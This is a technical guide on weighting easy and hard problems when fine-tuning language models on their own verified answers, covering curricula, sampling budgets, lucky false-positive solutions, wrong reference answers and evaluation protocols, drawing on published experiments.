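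A second test used ten types of problem from DeepMind Mathematics, each with easy, medium and hard versions. Qwen3-8B trained for three rounds, each weighted toward a different difficulty level, and the experiment varied that level's share of the problems. At a 60% share, for example, the first round had 60% easy problems, 20% medium and 20% hard. The gains below are in percentage points relative to an equal mix in every round, averaged over the ten types.

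| Share of each round from its own level | Mean gain | Types of problem that did worse | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47% | 1.0 | 1 | −1.1 |
| 60% | 2.1 | 0 | +0.3 |
| 73% | 3.1 | 1 | −2.7 |
| 87% | 3.7 | 2 | −4.4 |
| 100% | 2.1 | 4 | −6.6 |

A partial shift worked better than training on one level at a time. Mean accuracy was highest at 87% concentration, but two types of arithmetic problem account for about 80% of the total gain at that setting. At 60%, accuracy was no lower than with the equal mix for any type. The experiment left out types of problem for which the degree of concentration made less than one point of difference, so the typical gain over all types would be smaller. These results are better evidence for a mild curriculum than the theory is, because they are direct measurements of accuracy.

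### How much to sample in each round

A developer also has to divide the total budget between rounds. In *Spend Wisely*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2025) studied how many kept answers to train on in each round when the total is fixed. Each round's data contains some random error. Later rounds correct most of the error from early ones, but nothing corrects the error from the last round, so it helps to make the later training sets larger.

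In their theory, if every round keeps the same number of answers, $n_0$, then with probability at least one quarter the model stays short of the best achievable score by at least a constant times $1/\sqrt{n_0}$, however many rounds it trains for. If the number grows from round to round, the model can get arbitrarily close to the best score. In a simplified case that they solve exactly, the best plan is to multiply the number by the same factor every round. They report that increasing the number also worked better than keeping it constant in experiments on image denoising and on mathematics problems with a language model, and that multiplying by a fixed factor was often the more stable way to increase it.

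A plan that doubles the number of kept answers each round would split a total of 6,200 over five rounds as 200, 400, 800, 1,600 and 3,200. The original *STaR* recipe increased its training set more slowly, by 20% each round. AdaSTaR does the same, going from 320 answers in the first round to about 1,650 in the tenth.

The theory covers only the total amount of data, not its difficulty. There may be another reason to save draws on hard problems for later rounds. If the pass rate on a hard problem rises from 1% to 5% over several rounds, a correct answer takes 20 draws on average instead of 100. But if the pass rate barely changes, as in the toy model, waiting saves almost no draws.

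Guo and colleagues found some direct evidence that answers drawn in later rounds are more useful for training. They collected eight answers per problem from each of five rounds and trained InternVL2.5-4B on all the correct ones. Its mean score was 49.7%, compared with 48.1% when all 40 answers per problem came from the original model. With 80 answers per problem, Qwen2-VL-7B scored 41.3% using five rounds and 38.1% using only the original model. The number of draws is equal within each comparison, but the five-round method also requires training the intermediate models.

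Padding these pooled answers raised InternVL2.5-4B further, to 51.5%, but lowered Qwen2-VL-7B to 39.0%. Guo and colleagues suggest that Qwen2-VL-7B saw too much repetition. If only one of 80 draws for a problem is correct, that answer appears 80 times in the padded training set. Reweighting by loss would have the same effect, so a developer with a large pool should limit how much weight one answer can get.

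### More draws for hard problems, or easy problems first?

The two pieces of advice mostly concern different decisions. Quotas and equal weights determine how much each solved problem counts in training, while a curriculum determines which problems are worth sampling with the current model. A developer can follow both by starting with problems that the model sometimes solves and making the harder ones count as much as the easier ones. AdaSTaR combines them in this way. Liu and colleagues cite it as an example of easy-to-hard training, although its queue puts problems with low pass rates first among those that have waited equally long.

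The right balance also depends on which model writes the answers. Tong and colleagues sampled from a specialised mathematics model that didn't change during the project, so correct answers to hard problems would have been no easier to get later. When a model trains on its own answers, hard problems may take fewer samples in later rounds, and correct answers to them in early rounds are more likely to contain faulty reasoning. It therefore makes sense to sample hard problems heavily from the start in a single round with a strong source model, but to shift towards them gradually when a model learns from its own answers.

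For a model that learns from itself, the evidence points to a schedule like this:

1. Before each round, update the pass rates from the most recent draws.
2. Spend most of the draws on problems that the model can solve within the round's budget. With 16 draws, a problem with a pass rate of 6% has about a 63% chance of at least one correct answer.
3. Give every unsolved problem one or two draws, so that the developer notices when a group of them becomes solvable.
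4. Weight the solved problems equally in training, with a limit on how often one answer can count.
5. Keep all difficulty levels in every round, with perhaps 60% from the level in focus, and move the focus up when the pass rate on the next level has risen.

None of these experiments tests the whole combination. Step 5 depends most on the developer's own problems, because it works only if training on one level of difficulty helps with the next. Before committing to a schedule, a developer can test this by setting aside some problems from the harder level and measuring the model's pass rate on them before and after a round of training on the easier level.

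## How rebalancing goes wrong and how to check that it worked

Giving hard problems more weight also amplifies the errors in their data. Accepted answers to hard problems are more often right by luck, and a problem that looks hard may have a wrong reference answer. Test scores can also mislead, because changing the mix of problems usually changes the length and variety of the answers.

### Lucky answers gather on hard problems

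A verifier that compares only the final result accepts sound solutions and also flawed ones that happen to end in the right place. Let $s$ be the share of draws with a sound solution, and $\varepsilon$ the share of the other draws that reach the right answer anyway. The pass rate $p$ and the unsound share $u$ of the kept answers are

$$p=s+(1-s)\,\varepsilon,\qquad u=\frac{(1-s)\,\varepsilon}{p}.$$

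If 2% of the flawed draws reach the right answer by luck, the formula gives these figures:

| Draws with a sound solution | Pass rate | Unsound share of kept answers | Unsound answers in a quota of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90.2% | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| 30% | 31.4% | 4.5% | 2 |
| 1% | 3.0% | 66% | 27 |
| 0% | 2.0% | 100% | 40 |

In the last row, the most awkward for a developer, the model never solves the problem soundly but still fills the quota of 40 answers after about 2,000 draws, just within the 2,048-draw limit that Tong and colleagues analysed. Coverage goes up, and the counts don't show that all 40 answers are flawed.

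Suppose the easy, medium and hard problems among the 300 examples yield sound solutions at rates of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.01. Drawing eight samples per problem would keep about 1,000 answers, 3% of them unsound. A quota of 40 kept answers per problem would raise the unsound share to 24%, and over 90% of the unsound answers would belong to hard problems.

*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) uses the same formula and proves that, for problems whose first accepted answer comes on draw $N$, the expected unsound share rises with $N$. Human experts then checked accepted answers and found the same rise with the number of draws the problem had needed. Language-model judges underestimated the rise.

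The result depends heavily on how easy the answer is to guess. With four answer choices and random guessing, $\varepsilon$ is 25%, and 96% of the kept answers to the 1% problem would be unsound. If only one flawed draw in a thousand reaches the right answer, the unsound share falls to 9%.

### Measured rates of flawed reasoning

Synthetic arithmetic problems give the cleanest measurement, because a program can check the steps as well as the answer. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) tested models on problems with more operations than any in their training data. The last column below is calculated from the other figures.

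| Operations | Right answer and valid steps, share of all problems | Right answers with invalid steps | Implied ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.3% | 0.5% | 29% |
| 20 | 77.0% | 7.5% | 27% |
| 23 | 39.7% | 31.6% | 30% |

The chance that a flawed solution reaches the right answer hardly changes with depth. The unsound share rises because valid solutions become rarer, as the formula predicts. But $\varepsilon$ is around 30% here, far above the 2% assumed earlier. Some of the invalid solutions may contain only a small slip that didn't affect the result, so this figure probably doesn't carry over directly to other mathematics problems.

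In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had people check solutions to real competition problems step by step, ignoring minor errors. For Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, the share of right answers with flawed reasoning rose with benchmark difficulty. On AIME problems, this share was higher for general-purpose models than for mathematics models. Even a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model had a lower share than the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which more often jumped to an answer without deriving it. These tests didn't include models that reason at length.

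A newer test in *Reasoning Jury* (2026) did use AIME 2026 problems, with a panel of language models as judges. Right answers from the model nemotron-3-super averaged 0.99 defects each, including 0.17 that the panel judged fatal. So at most 17% of the right answers had a fatal defect, and fewer if some had several. Wrong answers averaged 2.31 fatal defects each.

*When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) gives much higher rates. It scored 10,734 reasoning records from three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and counted any record scoring below 0.8 as flawed. By that measure, 50% to 69% of right answers had flawed reasoning, depending on the model, and the rate was 55% on the easy problems of GSM8K. The strongest model had the highest rate, possibly because it wrote more, which gave it more chances to make an error. This threshold probably counts many faults that wouldn't harm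 a training set.

The kind of flaw therefore matters as much as how often flaws occur. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) distinguishes errors that don't affect the answer, such as finding $x=-5$ instead of 5 when the question asks for $|x|$, from "miracle steps", where the right expression appears after reasoning that doesn't lead to it. Training on miracle steps teaches a model to produce an answer without deriving it. On olympiad problems, logical fallacies and guesses made up most of the errors that human annotators recorded for *Right Is Not Enough* (2025).

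A developer can check for this by reading about 50 kept answers from each difficulty level, before and after rebalancing, and looking for a rate of flawed answers that rises steeply with difficulty. If none of the 50 answers at a level is flawed, the true rate there is probably below 6%. Koh and colleagues found a milder version of this effect in AdaSTaR, where favouring hard problems without a curriculum produced 9% more false positives.

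### Remedies for false positives and their costs

Developers can reduce false positives by making answers harder to guess, for example by turning multiple-choice questions into open ones or adding tests to programming problems. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, generated tests cut the mean false-positive rate from 8.27% to 2.11% on 257 problems. The median was just 0.60% before the new tests, so a minority of problems with weak tests caused most of the false positives. The number of problems with a rate above 5% fell from 81 to 27.

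Even that improvement leaves many flawed answers on the hardest problems. When 1% of draws are correct programs, the formula gives an unsound share of 89% before the extra tests and 68% after them. Extra tests can also reject correct programs, so the earlier check with known solutions still applies.

A second remedy is to check the steps. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) includes a prompt that asks a language model to find the earliest flawed step in a solution, ignoring whether the final answer is right. But a good enough judge is hard to find. Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o and two large open models with their human annotators and found all three unsatisfactory at detecting flawed solutions.

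Judges also reject correct answers. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) compared verdicts before and after the judge saw the reasoning behind an answer. The reasoning misled weak judges into accepting a wrong answer on 3.0% of samples and a strong judge on 0.6%. But the strong judge switched to rejecting a correct answer on 14% of samples.

Suppose a judge catches 80% of flawed solutions and rejects 14% of sound ones. On the problem with 1% sound solutions, it would lower the unsound share from 66% to 32%. It would also discard more than half of the accepted draws, so filling a quota of 40 would take about 3,200 draws instead of 1,300, plus a judge call for every accepted draw.

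Choosing the highest-scoring answer from a large batch does not make up for an inaccurate scoring model. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) shows that on a hard prompt, the chance of accepting a bad answer this way grows with batch size. Each additional bad answer is another that could receive too high a score.

A third option is to use agreement between solutions. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) keeps the reasoning steps that many sampled solutions share and removes the rare ones. This needs several solutions to the same problem, and hard problems often have too few. If two thirds of a hard problem's accepted solutions are flawed, the most common approach may be a flawed one, and the method may remove a rare but correct approach.

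The easiest safeguard is to leave the quota unfilled for problems whose pass rate could be due to luck. A model that passes a four-option question in 25% of draws does no better than random guessing. A developer can leave such problems out, or read the answers and keep one or two.

### Wrong reference answers use up the budget

Suppose, as before, that six of the 300 example problems, two in each group, have wrong reference answers, and that 2% of the draws on these problems match them. Filling the six quotas of 40 would take about 12,000 draws and add 240 wrong answers, while all 100 easy problems need only 4,400 draws. If no draw matches the wrong references, the six problems still use about 12,000 draws before they reach a limit of 2,048 each.

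If a few problems need an enormous number of draws per kept answer, especially at a level that people rated as easy, their reference answers may be wrong. Another warning sign is the same rejected answer in most of a problem's draws, because *Beyond Rejection Sampling* found that problems with higher error rates tended to have more varied wrong answers (a correlation of 0.55). Someone should check the reference answer before more of the budget is spent on such a problem. Pausing every problem that has no kept answer after 100 or 200 draws makes this check routine.

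### Near-duplicate solutions

Independent samples from a model tend to repeat its usual approach in different words, so extra answers can add little, and a full quota of 40 may contain only one idea. Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (September 2026) tested this in *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training*, using competitive programming problems at the edge of a model's ability.

They call a problem a *frontier* problem if the base model solves it at most twice in 64 draws. Their training set came only from 1,833 frontier problems in Cobalt, a programming collection. They compared ordinary sampling with two methods that ask Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model, to plan before it answers:

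1. The model proposes several approaches to the problem. In Verbalized Sampling, it lists them with estimated probabilities. In GROOT, it builds a tree of decisions and picks different paths through it.
2. The model writes one solution for each approach, with the approach in its prompt as a hidden instruction.
3. The developer drops solutions that mention the instruction, keeps those that pass the tests, and trains on them with the original problem as the prompt.

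The table gives the average scores on frontier problems from two other benchmarks, LiveCodeBench and OJBench, in per cent.

| Sampling for the training set | Training answers | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 5.2 |
| 4 ordinary draws per problem | 44 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 5.2 |
| 64 ordinary draws, high temperature | 1,080 | 0.3 | 2.1 | 7.9 |
| 4 draws with GROOT | 220 | 1.4 | 6.7 | 15.5 |
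| 4 draws with Verbalized Sampling | 194 | 1.8 | 7.6 | 17.5 |

Ordinary sampling with 64 draws found answers to 379 training problems, while GROOT with four draws found answers to only 155. The ordinary samples also included nearly five times as many answers to hard problems, but the model trained on them had about half the pass@64 of the model trained on GROOT's samples. Coverage and hard-problem counts can therefore badly mislead a developer who uses them to judge a rebalanced dataset.

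How the training answers were sampled mattered more than whether they were correct. When Gurung and colleagues trained only on answers that failed the tests, the GROOT model reached a pass@64 of 12.8 and the Verbalized Sampling model reached 14.8. Both beat the model trained on 1,080 correct answers from ordinary sampling. Within each planning method, correct answers still gave better results than incorrect ones.

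Variety may not be the whole explanation, because the planned solutions also changed how much the models wrote. The base model hit the limit of about 8,000 tokens on 3.4% of its answers to Cobalt training problems, compared with 28% for the GROOT model and 33% for the Verbalized Sampling model. Both evidently used much more computation per answer, which could account for part of their advantage on hard problems. Comparing the models at equal answer length would separate the effect of variety from that of length.

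To check a dataset for near-duplicates, a developer can take about 20 problems with full quotas and count the different approaches among each problem's answers. If most problems have only one or two, lowering the quota would lose little, and the saved draws could go to prompts that ask for a different approach. The planning methods use about 25% more computation per problem than the same number of ordinary draws.

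### Weaker results on easy problems and cut-off solutions

A dataset that leans too far towards hard problems can make a model worse at easy ones. Kordi and colleagues fine-tuned models on one difficulty level at a time. On BIG-Bench Hard, a mixed set of reasoning tasks, training on the hardest questions made models less accurate on the easy ones than they were before fine-tuning. In DART, the quota that gave easy problems the fewest answers also lowered GSM8K scores slightly.

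An average over all test problems can hide a drop in accuracy on easy ones, and Kordi and colleagues point out that benchmarks made only of very hard problems can't show it at all. A developer can check for it by reporting accuracy separately for each difficulty level, including levels where the base model already does well. If accuracy falls on an easy level, the developer can restore a minimum number of training answers for that level.

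Length limits can produce a false loss. On the full benchmarks, easy problems included, Gurung and colleagues found that GROOT and Verbalized Sampling had a slightly lower pass@1 than four ordinary draws. Doubling the length limit reversed the order:

| Training set | pass@1, limit of 8,000 tokens | pass@1, limit of 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 4 ordinary draws | 21.4 | 21.5 |
| 4 draws with GROOT | 20.6 | 22.1 |
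| 4 draws with Verbalized Sampling | 20.9 | 22.6 |

Much of the apparent loss of basic skill at the shorter limit came from answers that were cut off, which a developer would mistake for an effect of the new data. But the longer limit lets those two models use more computation, so a fair report gives the average answer length and the share of cut-off answers beside each score.

The same thing can happen during dataset construction. A tight length limit removes long sound solutions but keeps short guesses. If it removes half of the sound solutions to the 1% problem, the unsound share of the kept answers rises from 66% to 80%.

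### Is easy data enough?

All of these risks would be a poor trade if easy problems could teach a model to solve hard ones. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, made the best-known case that they often can. They tested models on hard questions after training on easy or hard ones, and measured how much of the benefit of hard training data the easy data recovered:

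$$\text{Supervision Gap Recovered}=\frac{\text{Easy}-\text{Unsupervised}}{\text{Hard}-\text{Unsupervised}}.$$

The terms are the model's accuracy on hard questions after training on easy data, after training on hard data, and without training. If a model scores 50% without training, 60% after training on hard data and 58% after training on easy data, the easy data recovers 80% of the gap.

For Llama-2-70B, the figure was usually between 70% and 100%. The questions covered school science, university-level science, general knowledge and GSM8K arithmetic. "Training" included showing the model eight or ten examples in its prompt, as well as using 160 examples to fit a simple classifier to its internal representations or to fine-tune a small set of added parameters. Hase and colleagues suggest that easy examples draw out knowledge the model already has, and that this works similarly at any difficulty.

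They also found that easy data can be better than hard data if the hard data has more errors. In a test on science questions, this happened once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard ones were wrong. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning can produce a far wider gap in quality, as in the earlier example, where 0.2% of easy answers and 66% of hard ones had flawed reasoning. The comparison isn't exact, since a kept answer with flawed reasoning still has the right final result, but it gives reason to doubt that more answers to hard problems always help.

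Kordi and colleagues tested the claim again in 2025, using their model-based measure to define ten levels of difficulty. They fine-tuned seven models on one level at a time and tested them on the others. Fine-tuning mostly helped on levels close to the training level. When the test level was much easier or much harder, accuracy could fall below that of the model before fine-tuning. On MMLU-Pro, a model fine-tuned on the easiest questions did well on nearby levels but much worse from the middle level upwards.

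Kordi and colleagues attribute the disagreement partly to how difficulty was measured. Hase and colleagues relied mainly on human measures such as school grade, so many of their "hard" test questions could have been easy for a model. They also used one measure based on model performance, with similar results, but it split the questions into only three groups.

The two studies also make slightly different comparisons. Supervision Gap Recovered compares easy training data with hard data. Kordi and colleagues compare each trained model with the untrained one and don't report results on the level used for training, so their tables contain no exact equivalent of "Hard" in the formula. On ARC, training on any level, easy or hard, gave almost no gain, so that result is a poor argument for collecting more hard answers.

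Even Hase and colleagues saw transfer weaken as the difficulty gap between the examples and the test questions grew. For university-level science questions, prompts with eighth-grade examples recovered 74% of the benefit, and prompts with third-grade examples recovered 57%.

Later results depend on the training method:

- **Supervised fine-tuning.** *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) trained models on small planning problems and tested them on larger ones. Every method improved results on the larger problems except plain supervised fine-tuning.
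- **Reinforcement learning.** *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) trained one model on each of five difficulty levels. On a test with equal numbers from each level, the models with harder training problems did best. They kept their ability on simple problems, and the models with easy training problems didn't carry over to harder ones.
- **On-policy distillation.** In this method, a stronger model gives feedback on answers that the learner writes. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) found that training on GSM8K and training on very hard DeepMath problems gave average scores less than two points apart. A varied mix of problems generally did better than either.

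One simple explanation for the distillation result is that the learner can get useful feedback on a hard problem without solving it, so hard problems don't drop out of training. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning gets no such feedback from failed samples.

Easy data seems to be enough when the base model already has the needed knowledge, the test problems are only moderately harder, and the answers to hard problems are unreliable. Adding hard problems is more likely to help when the model has to learn new techniques or when its pass rate is much lower on hard problems than on easy ones. DART's small gains on strong base models fit the first case, and its larger gains on general-purpose models fit the second.

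Neither Hase and colleagues nor Kordi and colleagues tested the usual setup for rejection-sampling fine-tuning, in which each problem has many model-written solutions. Each difficulty level that Kordi and colleagues trained on had about 75 to 1,200 questions, while DART has 590,000 answers. A developer therefore has to run the comparison on their own problems.

### A test protocol

The test should show whether the new mix helped, and whether it helped more than using the same resources for equal sampling. These two comparisons need separate baselines.

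1. **Set aside the test problems before sampling.** Sort them into levels using human ratings or a separate batch of draws from the base model. *Is it RL or Data?* offers a good design with generated counting problems. Training problems use number ranges with a span of up to 200 and two to five steps. A held-out set uses larger ranges and six to eight steps, and 500 GSM8K problems test transfer to a different task. The data splits also share no sequence of steps, so a model can't succeed by memorising a procedure.
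2. **Train a baseline matched in dataset size.** It should use equal sampling and have the same number of answers as the rebalanced set, as close as possible in total tokens and update steps.
3. **Train a baseline matched in total compute.** Count failed draws, preliminary batches, planning calls, judges and training. Then spend the same amount on equal sampling and keep every accepted answer.
4. **Measure pass@1 and pass@k at every level.** Give all models the same length limit, repeat the test with a longer one, and report how often answers run out of space.
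5. **Read some of the passing answers.** Compare the rates of flawed reasoning on hard test problems, because a model that guesses more often can also score higher.
6. **Repeat each training run with at least three random seeds.** Report the spread between runs as well as the mean.

In the 300-problem example, 2,400 draws give 415 answers if sampling stops at two correct answers per problem, and 968 if all problems are sampled equally. A size-matched baseline trains on a random 415 of the 968. A compute-matched baseline trains on all 968, with fewer passes over the data if necessary. If the rebalanced set beats only the size-matched baseline, its mix is better per answer, but the developer would have done as well by sampling equally and keeping all 968.

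Gurung and colleagues made a similar check for their planning methods. Planning adds about a quarter to the computation, so they also trained on eight ordinary draws per problem. The planned sets of four still did much better. They also trained on failed answers, which is another useful control because it shows how much of a gain depends on the verifier.

Pass@1 and pass@k can move in opposite directions. In *Learning from Saturated Data* (2026), direct preference optimisation on hard questions beat fine-tuning on correct answers by 4.8% on pass@1 but trailed it by 11% on pass@8. A developer who checks only one metric could therefore choose the wrong method for the model's intended use. High pass@1 matters for a model that answers once, but a model that will write the next round's training answers needs to solve each problem at least occasionally, which pass@k measures.

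To estimate pass@k, draw $n$ answers with $n$ larger than $k$. If $c$ of them pass, the estimate for one problem is

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k},$$

the chance that a random set of $k$ answers includes a passing one. Gurung and colleagues used 128 answers per problem for pass@64.

Pass@$k$ can be misleading at large $k$ when answers are easy to guess. If 2% of flawed solutions reach the right answer, a model that produces no sound solutions would still have a pass@64 of 73%. On AIME problems, Wang and colleagues found that pass@N included many more flawed solutions than a method that used a reward model to select one answer. Strong tests make this less of a problem in programming, so the high pass@64 scores from Gurung and colleagues are easier to trust.

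Tests on frontier problems also need new samples from the base model, because some of the failures used to select those problems were bad luck. In the Qwen3 experiment, the model trained on 44 answers barely changed and had the same pass@64 as the base model, so luck in the selection probably explains little of the gain.

Breaking scores down by difficulty shows where the gain comes from. GROOT raised pass@64 on LiveCodeBench from 57.7% to 65.4% for medium problems and from 20.0% to 28.0% for hard ones. It made little difference on the easy LiveCodeBench problems, where the base model already scored 97.7%, or on the hardest OJBench problems, where the score rose from 2.0% to 2.4%. A test set made up mostly of very easy or very hard problems would have shown almost no effect.

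The need for several seeds is clear from a second experiment by Gurung and colleagues, in which they trained each version of Nemotron3-Nano-4B only once. These are the pass@64 scores on its frontier problems from the two held-out benchmarks:

| Draws per problem | Ordinary sampling | GROOT | Verbalized Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8.8 | 19.9 | 20.8 |
| 8 | 14.9 | 15.4 | 17.1 |
| 64 | 11.9 | | |

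The planning methods lead by 11 or 12 points with four draws, but GROOT leads by half a point with eight. Ordinary sampling also does worse with 64 draws than with eight. Some of this variation may be real, but one run per cell isn't enough to distinguish it from chance.

Three versions with three seeds each make nine training runs. The sampling for DART took as long as 160 training passes, so nine runs of three passes each would add only about 17% to that time. A developer with less compute can run the comparison on a smaller model or a sample of the problems first, then confirm the result once at full size.
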